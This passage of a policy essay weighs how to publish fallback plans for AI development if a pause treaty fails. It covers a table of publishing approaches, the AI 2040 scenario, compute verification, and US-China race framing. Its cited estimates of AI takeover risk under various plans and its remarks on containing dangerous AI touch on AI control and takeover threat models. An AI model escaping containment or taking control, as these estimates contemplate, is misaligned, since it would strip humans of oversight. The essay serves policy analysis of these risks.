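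How much a fallback plan takes away from work on a pause depends on who writes it. An engineer who designs ways to contain dangerous AI inside a company probably wouldn't become a diplomat if the project were cancelled, but might build devices that let inspectors check what a data centre is doing. Kokotajlo has asked people with hardware skills to do that. Policy specialists have a harder choice, because they can cover only so much in an hour with a senator. Funders face the same choice with money, and Segerie suspects they find it easier to support a new research group than an advocacy group.

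Kokotajlo's Senate testimony shows how hard it can be to tell diversion from progress. He asked AI companies to be more open and to spend less of their computing power on automating AI research, perhaps 10 per cent instead of around half. Neither measure needs China's consent. In August his group had decided that it might be better to begin with American regulation and expand it into an international agreement later. They argued that this would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less advanced American work to copy. If they are right, the testimony was a step towards a treaty, but it would look more like a diversion if American rules satisfied Congress and the talks never began.

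### Choosing how to publish

Authors can avoid some of the harm without abandoning their fallback plans. The table gives five approaches, which can be combined.

| Approach | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Share it privately | Reduces the expectation effect, and the signalling effect unless it leaks | Outsiders can't correct mistakes |
| Publish it beside a preferred agreement | Reduces the expectation and diversion effects | Much more work, and readers may mistake hopes for forecasts |
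| State the risk of each plan | Reduces moral hazard | Rough guesses look precise |
| Attach a conditional offer to stop | Reduces alarm among rivals | Only someone able to stop can make the offer |
| Work on tools useful in both cases | Reduces diversion and strengthens the insurance effect | Leaves some dangers of a race uncovered |

Private circulation suits technical advice that only a few company engineers can use. It doesn't reduce moral hazard, because the people who receive the plan are the ones it might make complacent. The author also loses some credibility if the plan leaks, as President Carter's nuclear directive did. A plan that governments or the public would have to carry out needs criticism from people beyond the author's friends.

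AI 2040 publishes a fallback beside a preferred agreement. This makes it harder to mistake preparation for approval, but the format has confused readers in another way. The researcher Richard Ngo, who had helped to improve the draft, found it hard to tell which parts were goals and which were there for realism. Kokotajlo told Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* that the scenario is deliberately optimistic about the American government, which does what the authors recommend. In their reply to Krier, the authors said they wished they had separated forecasts from recommendations more clearly, and they have published a list of assumptions to help. A shorter fallback plan could make much of this clear on its first page by naming the agreement its author wants and explaining what would make the fallback unnecessary.

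Ngo also disliked that the scenario treats the world as already in a race with China. Larsen replied that people in Washington talk and think that way. Using officials' own terms may get a plan read, but it also repeats the assumption the plan is trying to change. An author could write "many officials believe they are in a race" without treating the race as a settled fact.

Stating the risks can correct a mistake that specialists easily make. One safety researcher described a plan for developers in a hurry, then admitted to having lost sight of how terrible a 10 to 20 per cent chance of AI takeover is. The figure had come to feel low because the researcher had once expected much worse. Readers of the original description might have thought the plan was acceptable, though the researcher considered it objectively unacceptable. Risk estimates can also mislead. Greenblatt's estimate for Plan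 A was 7 per cent in 2025 and is now about 19. A low figure could even increase moral hazard, since an official who read that Plan C carried a 20 per cent risk might decide that a treaty wasn't worth the trouble. Giving the full range of the authors' estimates for Plan C, from about 20 to 70 per cent, would make that less likely.

Researchers can write the terms of a conditional offer to stop, though they can't make the offer on a government's behalf. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, suggested something similar for people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25 per cent, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of the signs appeared. Sceptics could accept because they expect the signs never to appear. Mowshowitz liked the idea but asked who would make the agreement and who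 would honour it, since AI developers have already rushed past several of what people once called red lines. Company policies that depend on what competitors do have the same weakness.

Verification is the easiest kind of work for both sides to support, because tools that show where chips are and what they are being used for would help enforce a treaty and also let a government see whether its rival was sprinting. Kokotajlo estimates in an interview that verification would cost a few billion dollars for the initial hardware, plus 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. Segerie thinks existing methods are good enough to start with, so a lack of research may not be what is preventing an agreement. A list of the rival's data centres would be as useful for the sabotage in Plan B as for the inspections in Plan A, so the two governments would have to agree on who could see it and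 what would happen to it if the deal broke down.
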